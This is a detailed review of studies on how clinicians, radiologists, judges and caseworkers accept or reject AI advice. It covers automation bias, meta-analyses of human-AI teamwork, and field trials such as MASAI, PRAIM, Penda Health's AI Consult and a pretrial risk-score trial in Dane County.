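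To settle the question, researchers would need a group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attributed to a human colleague. If that group did as badly as the group told the advice came from ChatGPT, the objection would hold. If performance fell further with the ChatGPT label, that would be evidence of automation bias in the strict sense. Another group with no advice would show how much harm the recommendations did under each label. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge would help 72 AI-trained physicians who received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but it attributed all the advice to the model and so could not make this comparison.

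An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), also compared advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

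Inaccurate advice made diagnoses much worse in both groups of physicians, and the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still followed it.

The result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though it does not prove that the label has no effect. Each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from an AI. But there is no good evidence yet that the label makes wrong advice more harmful.

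Even if the label makes no difference, physicians receive AI advice and a colleague's advice in different ways. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, while software may give its answer before they have formed a view. A colleague can also answer questions and express doubt. One colleague's mistake usually affects a few patients, but a faulty model can give the same wrong advice to every clinician who uses it. The objection is therefore more convincing as a point about psychology than as a reason for hospitals to worry less about AI errors.

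### Does experience protect people?

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They had over 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, which surprised Dratsch.

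Expertise in the task also seemed to help in Gaube's experiment. When given wrong advice about two patients, 42% of the internal and emergency physicians misdiagnosed both, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Some of these physicians would have made the same mistakes without advice, and two cases are too few to show that a particular person is gullible. Within each group, none of the measured characteristics, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

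Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality was in a part of the lung that readers are known to overlook, behind the heart or at the very top. A system trained on radiologists' labels may miss abnormalities in the same places, and its errors would then tend to occur where its users are least able to catch them.

The later eye-tracking study suggests that experience may protect people less against omissions. Its readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser contrasts this with the readers' good judgement about false prompts. A plausible explanation is that experts can apply their knowledge to an area the AI has marked, but not to one they don't examine. The study had only ten readers and no inexperienced group, so it can't show whether less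 experienced readers would have been affected more.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, and that this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. Expertise helps doctors recognise bad recommendations, but it may also make them too ready to dismiss good ones.

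The dermatology experiment measured both under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) and over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) in the same physicians. In 171 cases, the physician was initially wrong and the assistant was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these and failed to do so in the other 61. In the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong, they gave up the correct answer 17 times. The rates of appropriate reliance were almost identical, at 64.3% and 64.6%, but under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers as over-reliance, because the assistant was right more often than the physicians when they disagreed.

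A warning that made these physicians reject all the wrong advice would have saved 17 answers, but they would have ended up worse off if it had also made them reject 18 of the correct recommendations they had accepted. This count treats all errors as equal, though, and in a clinic one dangerous treatment could outweigh many missed improvements.

Seeing a system fail can make people discount its later advice, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasting. There is weak evidence of the same effect among physicians. Physicians in Gaube's first experiment saw some wrong advice, and they rated the correct AI advice lower than physicians in the follow-up did, who saw only correct advice. The two experiments had different participants, so the wrong advice may not explain the difference.

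Errors do not always reduce trust, however. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with advice from a simulated AI that became much less accurate partway through. Participants reported more trust and less distrust after the decline, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Dietvorst's participants had seen how far the model's forecasts were from the actual results, but a person who is unsure how to classify an unfamiliar image may not notice that the advice is wrong, and so has no reason to trust the system less.

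## Do people with AI do better than either alone?

Right advice usually makes people more accurate and wrong advice makes them less accurate, so a system's overall value depends on the balance between these two effects. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) estimated this balance in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments (370 effect sizes) from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI.

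An effect size puts results from different tasks on a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test typically fall about 10 points above or below the average, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. But there was no synergy on average, because they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the test in the example, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and about 2 points lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

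| Experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The result for creating content comes from only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, but it differs significantly from the result for decisions. Decisions made up about 85% of the effect sizes and are the relevant category for most decision support.

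Whether the people or the AI did better alone made an even bigger difference. In one paper in the meta-analysis, people did several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, higher than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

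The overall average may be a little too pessimistic. Its baseline is the score of people alone or AI alone, whichever was higher, and when the two are close, the higher one is partly luck. The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

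Only ten papers included feedback on the right answers. With feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the benefit of feedback is still a hypothesis.

### Experiments with newer systems

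Most of the systems in these experiments were not generative AI, and there was some sign that results were improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect.

Later experiments have not continued that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

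The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, most of the models in it are probably older than those people use now.

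Reviews of medical studies show a similar pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. There is much less evidence on language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only two eligible studies of diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians alone, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to be informative.

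### When does overruling the AI help?

A simple calculation shows why the strength of the AI matters so much. Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right with probability *a*. The person responsible corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct answers. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the person left its answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person corrected it:

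accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone has accuracy *a*. The person improves on this only if the errors they correct, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the correct answers they spoil, *aw*. Rearranging gives the condition:

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

To improve on the AI's accuracy, a person must be right more than half the times they overrule it. This gets harder as the AI improves, because fewer of its answers are wrong. If the AI is 90% accurate, the person must be more than 9 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one. If it is 99% accurate, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

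Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 cases and corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is 90% accurate, the doctor corrects 50 errors, and to do better than the AI alone must wrongly change fewer than 50 of the 900 correct answers, or about 5.6%. If the AI is 99% accurate, the doctor corrects five errors and must wrongly change fewer than five of the 990 correct answers, or about 0.5%.

Some of the experiments can be checked against this condition. Skitka's students corrected about 47% of the cockpit aid's failures and spoiled about 5.6% of its correct prompts. The ratio of these rates was 8.3 and they needed 7.3, so they beat the aid by only two-thirds of an event. The AI was equally accurate on the hotel reviews and the birds, so both tasks required a ratio of about 2.7. The reported accuracies imply that people's ratio was at most 2.4 for hotel reviews and at least 7 for birds.

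An experiment in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) allows the same calculation for newer models. The researchers collected 3,957 questions like those that arise when people check AI systems, such as whether a plan is unsafe or a statement is deceptive. Groups of three people voted on each answer. Some groups had no AI help, some saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, and some worked through a question that Google's Gemini had already divided into parts and mostly answered.

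The table uses their results to work out what would happen if the group's answer always replaced the model's.

| Group | Right when the model was wrong (*c*) | Wrong when the model was right (*w*) | *c*/*w* | Ratio needed | Group's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 16.4% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 61.7% | 65.3% |
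| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| With Gemini's divided questions | 21.8% | 10.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 64.5% | 63.4% |

Both kinds of help made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. With Gemini's help, the groups caught far fewer of the model's errors, but they also rejected so many fewer of its correct answers that they scored about a point higher than the model. With Sonnet's help, they still scored lower than the model.

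These differences are small, and Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish what the help caused. The required ratios were also unusually low, because the researchers chose sets of questions on which a model scored below 70%. In tasks where models are right 95% of the time, people would need a ratio of 19.

People may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher quoted in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, argues that workers have less reason to inspect output carefully when they expect to find nothing wrong. If so, *c* falls as the required ratio rises.

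According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, keeping a physician involved to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Neal Khosla is chief executive of an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in that company and OpenAI.

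The formula supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. A physician who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on it by overruling it rarely and only for good reason. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error a physician catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error they introduce, the required ratio at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to 9.9.

### Why accurate advice did not help radiologists

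The formula describes how well people must overrule an AI, but not why they often fail to do so. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes they had only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each person's estimates changed.

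The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. A statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and the radiologists' own would have done better than the AI alone, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality and fell when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the correct answers.

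Someone who combined evidence perfectly would never do worse on average by having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. In the model that fit best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, when both weights should have been 1. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

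The second mistake amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that before the scan, the odds that a patient has pneumonia are 1 to 4, or 20%. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then gives a result that is also four times as common in patients with pneumonia. What the radiologist should conclude depends on where that result came from:

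- If the AI detected something unrelated to the shadow, its evidence is new. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%.
- If the AI only detected the same shadow, it has added nothing. The odds stay at 1 to 1, or 50%.

A radiologist who always treats the AI's judgement as independent of their own will say 80% in both cases, but in the second case they will have counted the shadow twice.

Giving the AI too little weight makes this error smaller but does not remove it. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by 4 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.4, instead of by 4. The estimate is then 59% in both cases, which is much too low when the AI's evidence is new and somewhat too high when it is not.

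This may also help reconcile the result with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions had a large influence. Even advice that a radiologist gives little weight can push them to the wrong answer if they are close to undecided.

Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests in the Wharton discussion that, given the radiologists' mistakes, a slightly less accurate AI could help people more if it used information they did not already have. The study's calculations support giving most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. But its AI was an academic model that was given only the X-ray, and a system that also used the clinical history would overlap differently with the radiologist's knowledge.

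### Can any rule guarantee an improvement?

If these mistakes were the only obstacle, software could take both opinions and combine them correctly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this is harder than it sounds. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are two possible answers, and all errors count equally.
- The person and the AI each give a probability.
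- Both are calibrated, so that of the cases they rate at 80%, for example, 80% turn out positive.
- A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, without using chance or any other information.

Under these assumptions, the only rules guaranteed never to do worse than both the person and the AI are those that essentially always follow the same one, switching only when the other is completely certain. Any other rule for combining their opinions will do worse than both in some possible set of cases.

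A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 20 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Do they have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 15 patients a probability of 80%, and 12 of them have the disease. The doctor gives the other five a probability of 40%, and two of them have it. The same is true of the AI. If each diagnoses the disease whenever the probability is above 50%, each is right about 15 of the 20 patients.

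Now suppose they follow whoever is more confident. Because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is, they diagnose the disease in all six patients they disagree about. They are wrong about all six, which leaves them right about only 12 patients. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. From calibration, they know how often each is right overall, but not who tends to be right when they disagree.

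With records of past disagreements, they could do much better. In this example, diagnosing the disease only when both probabilities are above 50% would be right for 18 of the 20 patients. The theorem doesn't rule out success with a method based on such records, or when the two parties' errors are known to be independent. Nor does it show that combining opinions usually fails. Peng and colleagues add that the exception for certainty suggests a workable arrangement in which one party decides and the other steps in only for obvious errors.

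The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined separate human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than humans or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors.

Shi and colleagues had less success, although people and models made different errors in their data too. Choosing the right source for every question would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried rules based mainly on each source's confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, model and method. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

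The theorem also assumes that the two parties exchange only probabilities, whereas in a conversation a person can ask for reasons, supply missing facts and notice a faulty step. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%.

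Working with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. In both cases, the person and model together did better than either alone. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. In that dataset, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

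This contrast suggests that conversation helps people recover from an AI's errors, but the two datasets also used different people, tasks and systems. A better test would randomly assign people to converse with a model or only read its answer. It would also need a model considerably stronger than GPT-4o, since people have fewer errors to correct when the model is more accurate.

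## What has happened in hospitals, courts and public services?

Most experiments on AI advice are brief, and the decisions in them affect no real patient or defendant. In real work, people may use a system for months under time pressure, and the outcome depends on much besides one decision. Field trials test whether advice still helps under these conditions. According to Sánchez, the strongest evidence that it does comes from breast screening and colonoscopy.

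### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with a procedure in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the image.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

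| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. They recalled 83 more women, so the number of healthy women recalled hardly changed.

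The result for interval cancers is weaker. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The difference of 11 cases, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as "fewer missed cancer cases", could therefore easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did.

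Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose significantly. Here it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

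Altogether, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers similar in both groups, so many of the additional 65 were probably cancers that women in the standard group also had but did not yet know about. Finding these early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

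MASAI compared two ways of organising the work, so it does not show how the system affected individual radiologists' judgement. The British readers in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues were more likely to miss a cancer when the AI had missed it too. The same may have happened in Sweden, but if so, radiologists found more extra cancers with the system's help than they missed because of it.

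The German PRAIM study gives a closer view of what radiologists did with the advice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose, one examination at a time, whether to use software with AI support. This software did two things:

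- It tagged examinations that looked clearly harmless as "normal" in the worklist, before anyone read them.
- It acted as a "safety net" for very suspicious ones. The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspected area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

The safety net alerted radiologists in only 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. The alerts therefore helped find cancers that radiologists had just passed over. Nobody yet knows how many of the other 1,156 alerts were for women who had cancer.

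The effect of the "normal" tag is harder to assess. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. Radiologists in the control group, who did not use the AI software, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it would have tagged, or 2.3 per 10,000. The lower rate with the software is consistent with the tag making radiologists less watchful, but the numbers are small, and the groups contained different women and a different mix of radiologists.

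Eisemann and colleagues found that, after statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI software to get through the "normal" examinations quickly and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The adjustment corrects for this, and the researchers checked it in several ways, but the size of the benefit still depends on it. About 60% of the additional cancers were in situ cancers of the milk ducts. Vara, the company that makes the system, took part in the research.

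*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes other ways of using AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the pair found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did. In a Korean study in which only one radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review warns against averaging these results with MASAI's because each study addressed a different question.

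### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Mammography systems look for one disease in one kind of image. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested a more general system that it built, called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

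In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they pressed it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The second version runs in the background each time a clinician finishes an important part of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell if there is advice the clinician may want to read. For a serious concern, it shows a red alert, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

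Penda gave this version of AI Consult to about half of its clinicians in a study of 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

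*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, in which 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; one had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

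Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because AI Consult comments on the notes and the reviewers graded them. The same concern applies to the error rates in the earlier study. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, and the model cost about 4 cents per patient to run.

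Clinicians in this trial often failed to act on sound advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Since so little of the advice was poor, most of the unjustified choices must have involved good advice that the clinician rejected or only partly followed. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem in this trial than over-reliance.

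Better use of the alerts might still have made little difference to recovery. Treatment rarely failed in either group, Penda already had a strong programme for auditing care, and the follow-up lasted only two weeks.

### Why doctors discount advice, or stop asking for it

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Denmark on how physicians weigh an AI result against a familiar test. In it, 372 primary care physicians received descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. They estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a test result and did both again. Some physicians saw a result from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, and others saw one from a hypothetical AI tool with the same accuracy.

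Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them essentially ignored it. These physicians practised and prescribed like the others, but their clinics used less technology in general. Many said they did not understand how the tool turned data into a diagnosis.

Not all of this gap was a mistake. Both tests had a sensitivity of 80%, so they came out positive for 80% of infected patients, and a specificity of 60%, so they came out negative for 60% of uninfected ones. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 50% chance of infection:

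- A positive result is twice as common in infected patients (80% against 40%), so the chance should rise to 67%.
- A negative result is three times as common in uninfected patients (60% against 20%), so the chance should fall to 25%.

A negative result should therefore change the estimate more than a positive one. Physicians understood this about the dipstick, but they treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative. They adjusted their estimates by roughly the right amount after a positive AI result but by too little after a negative one, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

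The physicians also counted evidence twice, as the American radiologists did in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. The AI tool already took the dipstick result into account, so a positive dipstick added no information to a positive AI result. Physicians were still more likely to prescribe when they saw both, even though the researchers had told them about the overlap.

The patients and the tool were imaginary, and physicians might reasonably doubt the stated accuracy of an unfamiliar product. So the experiment is better evidence of how physicians interpret a new kind of result than of how much they would prescribe in practice.

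Even doctors who are willing to use a tool may not keep using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built from several language models, in a hospital emergency department. The trial covered 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

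Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the trial. Each additional hour on shift also cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. If that rate held for eight hours, a doctor with a 67% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 13% chance at the end.

Yesil attributes the decline in use during shifts to fatigue. That may be right, but crowding could also build up during a shift, and fatigue within shifts would not explain why use declined from week to week. The odds of doctors using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they kept using it where they thought it was worth the trouble.

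### Risk scores in a bail court

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Huang and colleagues cite work by Stevenson and Doleac and the radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that experts lose much of a tool's potential benefit by disagreeing with it or misusing its information.

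The scores are also much less accurate than the best medical systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of these tools are simple formulas rather than modern machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, combines a person's age with eight facts about their charges and criminal record.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either sets cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to be released, or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The PSA estimates the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns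 these estimates into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the PSA in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

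The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it. Some decisions shifted towards cash bail and others away from it, so its overall use stayed about the same. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail and about one in nine of those for a signature bond. Catalan prison officials who use RisCanvi overrule it far less often, though the systems and decisions differ in many ways.

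The PSA's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. A decision counted as correct if the judge set cash bail for someone who would otherwise have missed court or offended, or accepted a signature bond for someone who would not have. Following the PSA every time would have meant setting cash bail for many more people who would have attended court and not offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions worse.

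The judge was therefore right to be selective, though seeing the PSA did not clearly make the judge better at spotting its mistakes. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the PSA, because its single recommendation reflects three risks and the analysis checks it against one at a time. For example, recommending bail for someone likely to miss court counts as a mistake in the analysis of violent crime.

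### Effects on different groups

A risk score can treat groups differently even if it ignores group membership. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, risk-scoring tools do not use race, but they usually use age, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants. Leaving out a characteristic can also do harm. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex may overstate women's risk.

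The judge's response then adds to or reduces these differences. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for 100 people in each of two groups, and the judge rejects 60 of the recommendations in the first group and 40 in the second. Then 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second must pay to be released, a difference that an audit of the tool alone would miss.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed white people, non-white people, men and women separately, and found that the PSA did not significantly change the accuracy of the judge's decisions in any of these groups. Only about 400 of the cases involved women, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in that group. The researchers tested whether the advice changed accuracy within each group, so their results do not show whether the groups receive equal treatment.

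The breast-screening trials report results by age and breast density. In MASAI, sensitivity rose by a similar amount across age groups and levels of breast density. In PRAIM, the estimated increase in detection ranged from 12% to 23% across subgroups, but several of these estimates were also consistent with no increase.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The PSA worked as its designers intended, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied what happened when a technical fault made another system show some wrong scores. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes their findings. The faulty system helped call workers decide which reports about a child's welfare needed a closer look, but it miscalculated some of the information about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services.

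The staff's decisions followed the correct score more closely than the one they were shown, although they had never seen the correct score. They could look up a family's history in the agency's records and had been trained to interpret such records without the system. When the score they were shown was too low, they often sent the case for a closer look anyway.

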